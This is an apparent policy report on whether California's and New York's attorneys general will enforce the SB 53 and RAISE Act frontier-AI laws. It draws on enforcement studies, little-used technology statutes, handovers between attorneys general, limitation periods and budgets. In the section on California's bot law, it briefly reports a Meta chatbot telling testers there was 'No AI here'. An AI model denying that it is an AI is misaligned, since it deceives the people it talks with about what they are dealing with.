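Elections can encourage cases against outsiders. Cohen and Li (2021), in *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement*, studied enforcement of the federal law against bribing foreign officials, using 8,677 public companies with operations in the United States and abroad. In the year before a US Senate election, a foreign company with a subsidiary in that state became 23% more likely to face enforcement. US companies in the same states saw no increase. On average, eight years pass between the bribery and the enforcement action, which gives officials wide latitude over when to act.

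The pre-election cases also looked weaker. They were less likely to reach court, more likely to end in a plea agreement, and led to smaller penalties relative to the bribes. Foreign companies in industries important to the state's economy faced less pressure. This suggests that officials avoided cases that might upset local voters, but senators do not bring bribery cases, so their influence has to be inferred from the pattern.

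*Tipping the Scales* (2015) finds a similar pattern by party in federal corruption prosecutions, comparing charges filed just before and just after elections between 1993 and 2008. Prosecutors were more likely to charge defendants from the party opposed to the president before an election than after it, relative to defendants from the president's party. Prosecutors who filed more pre-election cases against the opposing party were also more likely to become US attorneys, the presidential appointees who run federal prosecutors' offices.

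State financial regulators, by contrast, slow down before elections. *Gubernatorial Elections Decrease State-level Regulatory Actions of Investment Advisers*, by Berenberg-Gossler and Pina, uses 9,750 regulatory actions from 1990 to 2019 to compare states about to elect a governor with states that were not. State regulators took fewer actions from about four months before the vote. Activity by federal regulators and the industry's own regulatory bodies did not change, so a fall in misconduct is unlikely to explain the drop. The effect was modest, at most 13% of a standard deviation in the monthly rate.

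Under the RAISE Act, this result may be more relevant to incident reporting than to lawsuits. If New York's Department of Financial Services, which answers to the governor, behaved like the regulators in the study, it might refer fewer incidents to the AG before the 2030 governor's election. This is a guess based on a different kind of regulation, but the risk would remain even if James were eager to sue.

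In *Money and Cooperative Federalism*, González and You studied the relationship between donations and states' decisions to join federal environmental lawsuits. They examined 333 cases from 1998 to 2021 that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) settled in court with private companies. At least one state agency joined the EPA in 176 of them. In one case against Dow Chemical, Louisiana's environmental agency joined but Texas did not, although two of the four plants were in Texas.

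States were less likely to join when the defendant had donated to Republican state legislators. The link was strongest for legislators on environmental or land-use committees and absent for those on unrelated committees such as veterans' affairs. Donations to Democratic legislators and to candidates for governor made no difference. The committee pattern makes it more plausible that donations influenced states' decisions, but donations were not assigned by chance, as the winner of a close election nearly is. The study also mainly concerns environmental agencies, whose budgets legislators control.

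Heitz, Wang and Wang used close elections to study the EPA's enforcement of the Clean Air Act in *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulation*. A later version, *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, defines close elections as those with a margin under 5%. Politically connected companies polluted as much as others and were investigated as often, but faced less enforcement and lower penalties. Wiedemann, by contrast, found clearer signs of leniency at the investigation stage. If the EPA pattern applied to AGs, the effect of a company's donations would appear in the terms of its settlement rather than in the number of investigations.

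### Applying the results to two offices and a new law

The evidence on party is the most consistent. Democratic AGs lead somewhat more antitrust cases, and liberal states join more multistate suits. This is some reason to expect Bonta and James to be more active than a typical AG. But both are Democrats in liberal states, so these findings do not help predict which of them will sue first or which company they will choose.

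Donations may lead to lighter treatment, but nobody has firmly shown this for AGs. The best direct study has mixed results, and the stronger evidence, from environmental enforcement, concerns other officials. A donation from an AI company to an AG would therefore be a reason to examine the AG's decisions closely, but not good evidence of favoritism.

Dove's results give little reason to expect a rise in frontier AI cases before an AG election. The pre-election increase in Dove's study came only from AGs joining other states' cases, which is not an option for claims under SB 53. Also, neither state elects an AG again until 2030.

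The antitrust and bribery studies both suggest that enforcers are more lenient toward companies that employ many local voters. If that holds for frontier AI, New York should enforce more strictly than California, where several leading developers are based. California's record with its technology companies is better evidence on this point than a national average.

Almost all of these data predate current conditions. Wiedemann's election data end in 2018, and the longest antitrust series ends in 2019. There seems to be no statistical study from 2025 or 2026 of which companies AGs choose to sue. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) describes larger budgets and an influx of former federal lawyers into Democratic AGs' offices. It is a law firm's account for its clients and tests no theory, but if it is accurate, older estimates may understate what these offices can now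 do.

The new laws also lack some features that drew AGs into the cases in these studies. Provost found that AGs prefer large settlements, which SB 53's capped penalties are unlikely to produce. Federal agencies took part in 243 of the 644 multistate cases that Good Jobs First examined, and states filed slightly more antitrust cases when the US Justice Department did. No federal agency enforces an equivalent of SB 53.

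Finally, there are too few frontier developers for averages to be much use. In Wiedemann's data, 8 to 9% of the companies that had backed a narrow loser faced an investigation over four years. At that rate, ten frontier developers would face about one investigation between them in an AG's term. The real number could easily be higher, because these companies attract far more attention than a typical donor. But even if Bonta or James favored a donor or a local company, it could take decades to collect enough cases to detect it statistically.

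## Technology laws that attorneys general left unused

Because there are so few frontier developers to study, the histories of individual laws may be a better guide to enforcement than averages. States have given their attorneys general sole or primary authority to enforce several technology laws, and some of those laws went years without a public case.

An attorney general's office may have announced no cases under a law for any of four reasons. Companies may be obeying the law. The office may be warning offenders privately, or it may lack the evidence to prove a violation. It may also be neglecting the law, meaning that its staff could find and pursue violations but spend their time on other work.

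### Texas's biometric law

Since 1 April 2009, Texas has required companies to notify people and get their consent before capturing fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of faces and eyes for commercial purposes. Under *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 503.001*, the attorney general "may" sue for up to $25,000 per violation, but individuals cannot sue.

Nearly 13 years passed before Ken Paxton, Texas's Republican attorney general, sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, under the state's biometric privacy law on 14 February 2022. The National Law Review's *Texas AG Sues Meta Over Collection and Use of Biometric Data* (2022) describes this as the office's first suit under the law. Winston & Strawn's *Texas AG Sues Facebook to Enforce Biometric Privacy Law* (2022) reports "little to no enforcement" before then, which does not rule out warnings that never became public.

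Companies' compliance with the law doesn't explain the delay well. Paxton accused Facebook of collecting face scans without consent for more than a decade, through a feature that suggested whom to tag in a photo. Anyone who used the site could see this feature. Illinois has a similar law that lets individuals sue, and users there sued over the feature in 2015. Facebook settled for $650 million. Meta denied the Texas claims, and a settlement doesn't prove a violation, but the Illinois case suggests that lawyers with a reason to investigate could find grounds to sue.

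Paxton had been AG since 2015, and the penalty had not changed, so neither explains why he sued in 2022. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Facebook's parent company* (2022) describes several changes that preceded the suit. The Illinois settlement the year before had shown what such claims were worth. Conservatives had turned against large technology companies, and Paxton had sued Google a month earlier. Facebook had also announced in November 2021 that it would stop using facial recognition and delete more than a billion face templates, which gave Texas a reason to act before evidence disappeared.

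Paxton was also running in a contested primary while under indictment for securities fraud. He filed the suit on the first day of early voting and announced it in Marshall, a town that one of his challengers, Louie Gohmert, had represented in Congress. Paxton denied any connection and said his office had long planned the suit. That may be true, since an office can prepare a case for a year and still choose a convenient day to file it. The primary explains the date and place better than it explains the case itself.

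In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over five years. That was less than 1% of the hundreds of billions in penalties Paxton had talked of, but more than twice the Illinois sum. Paxton had also sued Google under the same law, and in 2025 Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle that case and others.

An AG enforcing SB 53 cannot expect a comparable recovery. The Texas penalty applies to each unlawful capture of biometric data, and Facebook had millions of users in the state. At $1 million per violation, California's AG would have to prove 1,400 violations of SB 53 to match the $1.4 billion Meta settlement.

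### California's supply-chain law

The closest precedent for SB 53 is the 2010 California Transparency in Supply Chains Act, because companies comply with it by publishing statements about themselves. Since January 2012, retailers and manufacturers with more than $100 million in worldwide receipts have had to disclose what they do to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. A company that does nothing can comply by saying so. According to the California Attorney General's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, only the AG can sue, and only for a court order requiring the company to comply.

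No AG is known to have sued under this law. Outsiders could normally learn little more than that, but in 2024 a legislative committee had the state's auditors look into it. The California State Auditor's *Tropical Forest-Risk Commodities* (2024) draws on interviews with the AG's staff and a confidential list of covered companies that the state's tax agency compiles.

The auditors describe no enforcement before April 2015, more than three years after the law took effect. The AG's office then wrote to companies on the list, which had 30 days to report whether they were complying or explain why they were exempt, according to The National Law Review. Staff checked company websites into 2016 and sent notices to 61 businesses that seemed to be breaking the law. All 61 eventually complied, so the office sued none of them. A search of court records would therefore have missed the one period when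 the office actively enforced the law.

The checks stopped after 2016. The auditors drew a random sample of 95 companies from a recent list of more than 3,100. In the sample, 59 companies had published no disclosure, 16 had published a defective one, 10 had no website that the auditors could verify, and 10 complied. The law may not cover some companies on the list, and the auditors warn against applying their results to all of them. But 75 of the 95 companies failed the test, so compliance can't explain the lack of enforcement.

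Lack of evidence is not a good explanation either, because anyone can check whether a company's website has a disclosure. The office did have trouble knowing which companies to check, because the list omitted 14 of the 25 largest US retailers and manufacturers. The office told the auditors that investigating unlisted companies would go beyond the law, but it also said it could subpoena them, so the gaps in the list are at most a partial excuse.

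A senior lawyer in the office gave the auditors more direct reasons: staff had moved to lawsuits against the federal government, and in 2020 the office had considered another round of checks but chosen other priorities. The lawyer had also believed that the list barely changed from year to year. But the office had not compared the lists, and the list it received in 2023 had about 300 more companies than the previous one.

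This is the most direct evidence so far that suing the federal government takes lawyers away from enforcing state law against companies. But the office had an interest in giving a respectable excuse, and this one doesn't explain the whole period. The checks did not resume between 2021 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president and California had much less reason to sue, so the lapse in those years is best described as neglect.

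SB 53 should be easier to police in some ways. It covers a handful of well-known companies, and its penalties give the AG more leverage than a court order alone. Outsiders can also read the published frameworks and complain, as a watchdog group did about OpenAI in February 2026. But an AG needs internal records or a tip from an employee to find out whether a company is following its framework.

### The bot and connected-device laws

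Since 1 July 2019, California has banned the use of bots that pose as humans to sell something or influence a vote. The law has no enforcement clause, but in *Siri, Who Are You?* (2018), Davis Wright Tremaine expected the attorney general, and perhaps local prosecutors, to enforce it through the unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A legislative committee estimated that enforcement would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which ABTL (2019) took to mean less than one full-time attorney a year.

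The California Attorney General seems to have brought no public case under the state's bot law. The office's *Privacy Enforcement Actions* lists none, although the list is incomplete and the office might not classify a bot case as a privacy matter.

Bots do deny being bots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes tests by WIRED magazine in which a Meta chatbot modeled on a celebrity chef insisted there was "No AI here". But Meta had labeled the messages as AI-generated, and the law protects anyone who clearly discloses the bot. A prosecutor must also prove intent to mislead people about the bot's identity in order to knowingly deceive them about what it says. The most likely reason the law has gone unused is a lack of evidence, largely because of how the law is worded.

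Free-speech concerns may also have discouraged a test case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised several when it first considered the law in 2018, according to its *AB 410* (2025). The 2025 bill would have named the AG and local prosecutors as enforcers. It passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2, but a Senate committee held it that August, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

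California's connected-device law, *SB327*, has applied since 1 January 2020. It requires manufacturers to build reasonable security into products that connect to the internet, for example by giving each device its own password or making the owner set one. It rules out private suits and leaves enforcement to the AG and local government lawyers. The law does not appear in the AG's list of privacy cases either.

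Manufacturers are plausibly complying with California's law on default passwords. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026), a study of security advice for household devices, cites a survey of 270 products. Researchers found documentation for 170 of them, and only 4.7% of those, or about eight products, had a documented default password. Some manuals may omit such passwords, so the true share could be higher. California's law may also have contributed little to the low share, because Britain banned universal default passwords in 2024 and many manufacturers sell the same products in both places.

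The lack of public cases under California's device security law may also be weak evidence of how AGs treat insecure devices. Before California passed the law, AGs had already used general consumer law against manufacturers with poor security, according to HWG (2019). An AG could still sue the maker of an insecure camera without citing the newer statute.

### Student-data laws in California and New York

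California has required education-technology companies to protect pupils' data since January 2016. Its AG first enforced that law almost ten years later, on 6 November 2025, when Bonta, James and Connecticut's AG announced a $5.1 million settlement with the software company Illuminate Education. The case was the first under Connecticut's student-data law and the second major one under New York's, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025). New York's law dates from 2014, and James had used it in February 2024 in a $750,000 settlement with the College Board, which runs the SAT.

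The Illuminate case began after a hacker's breach that affected three million students in California. For more than 434,000 of them, the stolen data included sensitive details such as medical information. Bonta's office found that Illuminate had left former employees' logins active and had failed to monitor for suspicious activity. These failures existed before the breach, but the AG had no obvious way to see them. This fits the prediction that AGs act more readily on visible injuries than on hidden lapses.

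The case also took three years and ten months to settle after Illuminate discovered the problem in January 2022. If Bonta's office had started investigating a breach of SB 53 on the day that law took effect, a similar timetable would put the result in late 2029. The complaint also cited two older laws, on data security and medical confidentiality, so the case did not depend solely on a statute the office had never used.

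### Two laws that attorneys general enforced sooner

A law that only the AG can enforce can still be used soon after it takes effect. Texas's general privacy law, which only the AG can enforce, took effect on 1 July 2024. Paxton had announced a dedicated privacy team the month before. On 13 January 2025 he sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity over location data collected through phone apps. That was about six months after the law took effect, whereas the same office had left the biometric law unused for almost 13 years.

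California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, took effect in January 2020, and the AG could enforce it from that July. The first public settlement, $1.2 million from the cosmetics retailer Sephora, came in August 2022. Before then, the AG's office was sending companies warnings, which a count of public cases would miss. Companies had 30 days at the time to fix a violation after receiving a notice, and in July 2021 Bonta reported that 75% of those notified had done so.

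Staff do much of this work in sweeps, checking many companies at once for the same problem. The California Attorney General's *Privacy & Identity Theft* traces the Sephora settlement and a later one with Sling TV to sweeps. The penalties have since grown. General Motors agreed in May 2026 to pay $12.75 million, the largest civil penalty under the law so far, according to Parker Poe's *California's Record Privacy Act Settlement Sets Enforcement Floor* (2026).

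Both laws had staff assigned to them. The state auditors contrasted California's privacy team, which looks for violators without an official list, with the lack of checks under the supply-chain law. Two examples are too few to establish a rule, but whether Bonta assigns lawyers to SB 53 may be a better early sign of enforcement than the number of cases.

### The first eleven months

| Law | In force | Who may sue | First public AG case | Wait | Likeliest reason for the wait |
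|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California supply chains | January 2012 | AG | None known | Almost 15 years so far | Private warnings in 2015–16, then neglect |
| Texas biometrics | April 2009 | AG | February 2022 | Almost 13 years | Neglect |
| New York student data | 2014 | AG; the education department also enforces | February 2024 | About 10 years | Unclear |
| California student data | January 2016 | AG and local prosecutors | November 2025 | Almost 10 years | Lack of evidence before a breach |
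| California bots | July 2019 | AG and local prosecutors, through general law | None known | Over 7 years so far | Violations hard to prove |
| California connected devices | January 2020 | AG and local government lawyers | None known | Almost 7 years so far | Possibly compliance |
| California general privacy | January 2020 | Mainly the AG at first | August 2022 | 2 years 7 months | Private warnings |
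| Texas general privacy | July 2024 | AG | January 2025 | 6 months | Little delay |

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months without a public case. Public records show no enforcement of seven of these eight laws in their first eleven months; the exception is Texas's general privacy law. Eleven months without a case is therefore normal, both for laws that AGs later used often and for laws they have never used.

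The table can't show how often attorneys general leave laws of this kind unused. Lawyers and journalists tend to write about a statute when an attorney general first uses it or when its disuse becomes obvious, so laws with ordinary enforcement records are easy to miss.

### Records that could explain a silence

A search for public cases can't show which of the four explanations applies, because it would find nothing under any of them. The reason can also change, as it did with the supply-chain law. Other records would help, but each is useful for a different question.

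Testing for compliance requires checking a sample of companies, as the state auditors did. Outsiders can check whether each developer has published the documents SB 53 requires, but to check whether a developer followed them, they would need the unredacted framework and the company's internal test records.

When an attorney general warns companies privately, the office's files will contain letters, subpoenas and signed promises. A log of tips and referrals would show whether the office had any evidence. If the log were empty, lack of evidence would be a reasonable explanation for not using the law. Neglect would be much more likely if the log held credible tips that nobody had followed up and time records showed no lawyer working on the law.

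Few of these records are public. California's annual summaries, due from January 2027, may show that the state received reports, but they don't have to show what the AG did about them. If a year had many reports and no lawsuits, the AG could have warned companies privately or neglected the reports.

An audit could settle the question, because California's state auditors can examine confidential files and interview the staff involved. The legislature could order one for SB 53 at any time. The supply-chain law was not audited until it was 12 years old, and then only as part of a report on the state's purchases of beef, soy and palm oil.

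## What happens to cases when the office changes hands

A change of attorney general can help show why a law goes unused, because the statute, the company and most of the staff stay the same while a new person makes the decisions.

A change of attorney general is only a rough test of how much the officeholder matters, because AGs do not leave at random and courts keep issuing rulings in the meantime. The evidence also overrepresents lawsuits that continue under a new AG, which can be followed through court filings, because an investigation that a successor abandons may leave no public record.

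### What a successor inherits

Lawsuits belong to the state. In California the plaintiff is "the People of the State of California" whoever the AG is, so a case continues until somebody acts to end it. Dropping it takes a public filing, which the defendant and reporters will notice. Court orders, including settlements that a judge has approved as orders, are even more durable because they bind the company until they expire or a judge changes them.

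An investigation that has not reached court has much less protection than a filed case. A new AG can stop issuing subpoenas, move the lawyers to other work or leave a file unread without telling the public. Even after a lawsuit, the AG can let the deadline for an appeal pass or stop checking whether a company keeps its promises.

Most staff lawyers stay when a new AG takes office. *An Overview of the Office of State Attorney General* (Tierney, 2024), by the former Maine AG James Tierney, who has advised AGs' offices in more than half the states, reports that most serve under several AGs of both parties, although few have any legal job protection. The roughly 1,300 lawyers in the California AG's office are civil servants, so a new AG there would find it hard to replace them. But the AG still decides what staff lawyers work on.

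### Microsoft: two changes of party

In May 1998, 20 states, the District of Columbia and the US Justice Department sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. The AGs of New York and California, Dennis Vacco and Dan Lungren, were Republicans. Two Democrats, Eliot Spitzer and Bill Lockyer, replaced them in January 1999, in the middle of the trial, and kept their states in the case.

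New York and California responded differently in November 2001, when the Justice Department, by then under President George W. Bush, settled with Microsoft. Spitzer and eight other AGs accepted the deal, while Lockyer, eight other AGs and the District of Columbia held out for tougher terms. Both states had gone through the same change of party in the same month, so the handover cannot explain why they chose differently.

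The effect of the change of president is also hard to isolate. In June 2001, an appeals court threw out the order to break up Microsoft, a ruling that would have weakened any administration's position.

A judge approved most of the federal terms in November 2002, and only Massachusetts and West Virginia appealed. The other holdouts accepted the ruling, so they could stop litigating without withdrawing a lawsuit.

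Monitoring continued after the people who brought the case had left office. In January 2008 the judge extended much of the court order at the request of several states, including California and New York, although the Justice Department had not asked for this. The elected AGs of those two states, Jerry Brown and Andrew Cuomo, had been in office for only a year.

### Exxon: an investigation that survived a resignation

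New York AG Eric Schneiderman subpoenaed Exxon in November 2015 over what the company had told the public and investors about climate change. He resigned in May 2018 after several women accused him of physical abuse. He had not sued Exxon by then, so his successor could have dropped the investigation.

Tierney predicted "No change — zero" for the office as a whole (Goldmacher and Feuer, 2018, *Eric Schneiderman Set Himself Up as Trump's Foil. What Happens Now?*). He was right about Exxon. Barbara Underwood, the state's solicitor general, took over as AG and sued the company in October 2018. Letitia James inherited the lawsuit in January 2019 and took it to trial that fall. In December the judge ruled that the state had not proved its case.

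All three AGs were Democrats, and Underwood was already one of the office's most senior lawyers. The investigation was also famous. Exxon had sued in federal court to stop it, and dropping it would have made national news. A confidential inquiry into whether an AI developer followed its own safety framework would be much easier to abandon. The office lost at trial, which shows that offices can carry on with weak cases as well as strong ones.

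### Meta: five years and many attorneys general

The states' case against Meta over children's use of Instagram and Facebook gives the widest comparison. *Attorney General Bonta Announces Nationwide Investigation into Instagram's Impact on Young People* (2021) lists the eight states that led the investigation in November 2021: California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont. By August 2026, when Meta agreed to settle, Rob Bonta of California was the only one of the eight AGs still in office. Each of the other seven states had a new AG from the same party as its 2021 AG.

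Seven of the eight states joined the settlement. Florida did not, but a change of attorney general cannot explain its absence. Florida had filed a separate suit in October 2023, according to the local news site New Santa Ana, under the same attorney general who had helped launch the investigation.

Before Nebraska's AG office changed hands, people who knew it predicted what the change would mean for its cases. Doug Peterson, a Republican who had helped lead several investigations of technology companies, did not run again in 2022. In Cozen O'Connor's *Nebraska*, a podcast recorded before the election, his former consumer-protection chief, Meghan Stoppel, said that much would depend on how many of the staff the next AG kept. Another of the firm's lawyers thought it was hard for a state to leave a case it had joined. They also expected companies under investigation to use the change of AG to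 argue their side again. The new AG, Mike Hilgers, joined the suit against Meta in October 2023 and the settlement in 2026.

Virginia's attorney general's office changed party twice during the case against Meta. The state took part in the investigation from 2021, under a Democratic attorney general. Jason Miyares, a Republican, took office in January 2022 and brought the state into the lawsuit in 2023, according to WYDaily's *Virginia Joins 32 States Suing Meta* (2023). Jay Jones, a Democrat, replaced Miyares in January 2026 and joined the settlement that August. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta*, credits work done "throughout several administrations".

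Jones was willing to reverse Miyares on other matters. WTVR's *Virginia AG Jay Jones launches sweeping legal actions on first day* (2026) reports that he began by ordering a 30-day review of all the office's litigation, withdrawing the state's position in a voting-rights case against Virginia Beach and joining a series of suits against the Trump administration. So the Meta case continued after a review that could have ended it, and the sharpest changes came in disputes that divide the parties.

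New Jersey's attorney general's office stayed with the same party, but many of its senior staff changed. Jennifer Davenport became acting attorney general in January 2026 and appointed a new first assistant, chief counsel and chief of staff. She kept the solicitor general and moved the previous chief counsel to another senior post, according to *New Leadership in New Jersey* (Hearon, Josephson and Boden, 2026).

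Her predecessor, Matt Platkin, left to found a law firm and took several senior litigators with him. The firm is now suing OpenAI for a private client (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). New Jersey still took the Meta case to trial in August 2026, as one of four states alongside California, Colorado and Kentucky, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026).

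Meta settled in the trial's second week. It agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if its main rivals adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The deal, which needed a judge's approval, also provides for an independent auditor who can take concerns directly to the AGs. The payments would continue long after Bonta's last term ends, so his successor will have to decide how closely to watch the company.

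| State and case | Handover | Party | Stage | What the new AG did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Microsoft | January 1999 | Republican to Democrat | On trial | Continued, then settled in 2001 |
| California, Microsoft | January 1999 | Republican to Democrat | On trial | Continued, and rejected the 2001 settlement |
| New York, Exxon | May 2018 | Both Democrats | Investigation | Sued five months later |
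| New York, Exxon | January 2019 | Both Democrats | Lawsuit filed | Went to trial and lost |
| Virginia, Meta | January 2022 | Democrat to Republican | Investigation | Sued in 2023 |
| Nebraska, Meta | January 2023 | Both Republicans | Investigation | Sued in 2023, then settled |
| Virginia, Meta | January 2026 | Republican to Democrat | Lawsuit filed | Settled |
| New Jersey, Meta | January 2026 | Both Democrats | Lawsuit filed | Went to trial, then settled |

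No new AG dropped the case in any of the table's eight handovers. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the handovers involve only three defendants, all giant companies, and the four Meta handovers belong to a single national effort. The table also can't give a survival rate, because nobody has a list of the investigations that new AGs quietly closed.

### Tierney's explanation

Tierney, the best-known expert on these handovers, bases his account on decades of advising AGs rather than on a count of cases. Hogan Lovells' *Inside State AG*, a podcast interview with him about the 2026 elections, covers why multistate investigations "generally survive" a change of leadership, and when they don't.

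His written overview suggests a reason. Lawyers who handle large consumer and antitrust cases specialize, know their counterparts in other states and work on a shared case like "a single national law firm". If one state's AG leaves office, the other states still have the evidence, the witnesses and a plan for trial, so the new AG can stay in the case with few additional resources.

The same overview also gives reasons to expect some cases to fail. Tierney writes that consumer protection work is the most likely to reflect an AG's own philosophy, because no state agency is the client. He adds that recent elections have led to "dramatic and unprecedented changes" in some offices. A coalition can also depend heavily on one large member. After Republicans lost the Texas office in November 2026, Tierney told NPR that other conservative offices lacked its size and number of lawyers (*New wave of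 Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system*, 2026).

By this reasoning, a case under SB 53 or the RAISE Act would be less likely than the Meta case to survive a change of attorney general. Only one state's AG can seek each law's penalties, so no other state's team could continue the claim if a successor lost interest. A joint consumer-protection suit over the same conduct would probably have a better chance of continuing.

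### A test in January 2027

A better test of what happens to investigations that haven't yet led to a lawsuit will soon begin. In August 2026, 15 Republican AGs demanded that OpenAI preserve its records about a security incident. Brenna Bird of Iowa led the group (Knowles, 2026, *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records*). Bird then lost her seat 51% to 49%. Three of the group's states, Iowa, Kansas and Texas, will have Democratic AGs from January.

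Alabama's inquiry looks more secure because Katherine Robertson, who was leading it in September as the AG's chief counsel, has since won the election for AG. She complained that month that OpenAI had not handed over everything the state had subpoenaed (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*).

A change of party need not end Iowa's interest. Its next AG, Nate Willems, campaigned on consumer protection and corporate accountability, and many of the incoming AGs are skeptical of AI, according to WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026). If Iowa takes no further public action while Alabama continues, that would be some evidence that investigations that haven't led to a lawsuit depend on who holds the office. It would not be conclusive, because Willems might decide that California's suit against OpenAI was enough.

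### If Bonta or James leaves

California and New York both kept their incumbent attorneys general, so neither office will change hands in January. If Bonta and James serve full terms, California will get a new attorney general in January 2031, and New York could too.

In California, the governor would nominate a replacement, and both houses of the legislature would have to confirm the nominee. Xavier Becerra will be governor from January 2027. New York's legislature fills the vacancy itself, as it did when it appointed Underwood in 2018. Democrats would control the choice in both states.

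Elsewhere, AGs who leave early have also tended to be succeeded by someone from the same party. Missouri, Wyoming and Alaska got new AGs during 2025, and all three offices stayed Republican, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways to the State Attorneys General Election Day 2025*. The Exxon and New Jersey handovers are therefore closer precedents than Virginia's.

An early vacancy in California would also give Becerra, whose administration will receive the incident reports, a say in who decides on lawsuits.

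Whether a successor inherits the suit against OpenAI depends on how quickly the case moves. The states settled with Meta 34 months after suing. At that speed, the OpenAI case would end around September 2029, while Bonta is still in office. The Microsoft case took almost four and a half years from filing to judgment. If the OpenAI case took that long, the next attorney general would make the final decisions in 2031.

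The new AG's early decisions would be the best clue to whether investigations that have not become lawsuits will continue. Foley & Lardner, a law firm that advises companies on AG investigations, suggests watching the choice of deputies and bureau chiefs, the first speeches and the first litigation decisions. A new AG who left the technology lawyers in place would be more likely to continue their work.

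### How long an ignored violation stays open

A new AG who wants to pursue an old violation has to sue before the statute of limitations runs out. The penalty clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't set a time limit, so each state's general limitations rules should apply, although no court has decided this yet.

California allows one year to sue for a statutory penalty payable to the people of the state (Code of Civil Procedure, section 340). New York allows three years to sue for a statutory penalty (Civil Practice Law and Rules, section 214). Older laws give an attorney general more time.

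| Type of claim | Time to sue | Earliest violation a new AG could reach in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 penalty | 1 year | January 2030 |
| California unfair competition law | 4 years | January 2027 |
| RAISE Act penalty | 3 years | January 2028 |
| New York law on repeated or persistent fraud or illegality | 6 years | Any since the RAISE Act took effect |

If Bonta ignored a false safety statement from January 2026, the right to seek SB 53's penalty for it would expire in January 2027, with four years of his new term remaining. His successor could seek penalties only for violations from roughly the last year before the handover. In New York, a new AG could pursue violations up to three years old, which would exclude any from the RAISE Act's first year.

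Some exceptions could save a late claim. Judges sometimes start the limitations period only when the plaintiff discovered the violation or should have done so. That might save a claim over an incident the company hid, but the argument would be weak if the AG's office had long had an employee's tip about it. A company that never publishes its framework might also be committing a continuing violation, which would preserve part of the claim. During an investigation, the AG can also ask the company to sign an agreement pausing the limitations period, which would normally still bind the company after the AG left.

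In California, a new AG might also be able to use older law to sue after a claim has expired. The unfair competition law bans "unlawful" practices, which include breaches of other statutes. In *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000), the California Supreme Court applied that law's four-year limit to a claim over unpaid wages, even though the wage law had a shorter one. A new AG could try the same approach with a breach of SB 53. The maximum penalty would be far smaller than under SB 53, but the AG could also ask for a court order. New York's law with a six-year limit also allows court orders and restitution, but it requires repeated or persistent illegality, and a single late report would probably not qualify.

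Because developers must keep unredacted documents for five years, a new California AG could find clear proof of a violation up to four years after the deadline for seeking SB 53's penalty for it.

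## Budgets, fee contracts and the cost of a frontier AI case

An attorney general who wants to sue before a claim expires also needs available lawyers and money to hire experts. California's budget papers show roughly what resources its attorney general's office has for SB 53 and what a case would cost.

### Staff for the new laws

California's attorney general runs the state Department of Justice, whose work ranges from defending state agencies to seizing illegal guns. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) puts the governor's proposal for the department at $1.3 billion for the fiscal year that began in July 2026, including $691 million for legal services. The department has roughly 6,100 positions. These totals are a poor guide to the resources available for consumer protection, one of many sections that share the money.

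To carry out SB 53, the California attorney general's office requested eight permanent positions and $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year, according to the Assembly Budget Committee (2026). The request includes $250,000 for outside technical consultants. The staff would review employees' reports about AI developers, write the annual report on those reports and enforce the law. The Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan* approved the request in full. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state budget on 29 June 2026 (LAAC, *Governor Newsom signs FY26-27 budget, including much-needed support for legal aid*, 2026), but the enacted amount for SB 53 may differ from the request.

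The timing of the budget request may help explain why the AG has brought no public case under SB 53. The request covers the year from July 2026, six months after the law took effect. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that the office told legislators in August 2025 that it could not take on the work without new money. The office may therefore have had no dedicated staff for the law's first six months.

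Eight positions may also allow the AG's office to do more than it first expected. The office estimated its staffing needs when the bill still required it to receive incident reports and summaries of outside audits. In September 2025, legislators moved the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audits, but the AG's office still asked for eight positions. The emergency office requested two positions and $618,000 for its share of the work.

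Other requests from the same budget give a sense of scale. The antitrust figures come from Eichelberger (2026).

| Work for the California AG | New positions | Cost in 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 4 | $1.2 million |
| Illegal online gambling | 3 | $1.1 million |
| Warning labels on social media | 2 | $0.6 million |
| Antitrust cases | 16, rising to 34 the next year | $4.1 million, rising to $8.6 million |

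The gambling request is the most useful comparison because it includes a forecast of cases. The office expected two lawyers and a secretary to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026). At that rate, eight people could handle three to five cases at a time. The number for SB 53 is probably lower, since some of the eight are analysts and computer specialists, and a frontier developer can afford a much more expensive defense than most gambling sites.

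Technical knowledge may be harder to get than lawyers. In its request for the law on AI-generated content, the office said it lacked the legal and technical resources to check AI companies' disclosures at the scale required. A 2025 bill would have required the AG to build a team with AI expertise (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, *SB 69 (McNerney)*, 2025), but a committee held the bill that August (LegiScan, *CA SB69*, 2025).

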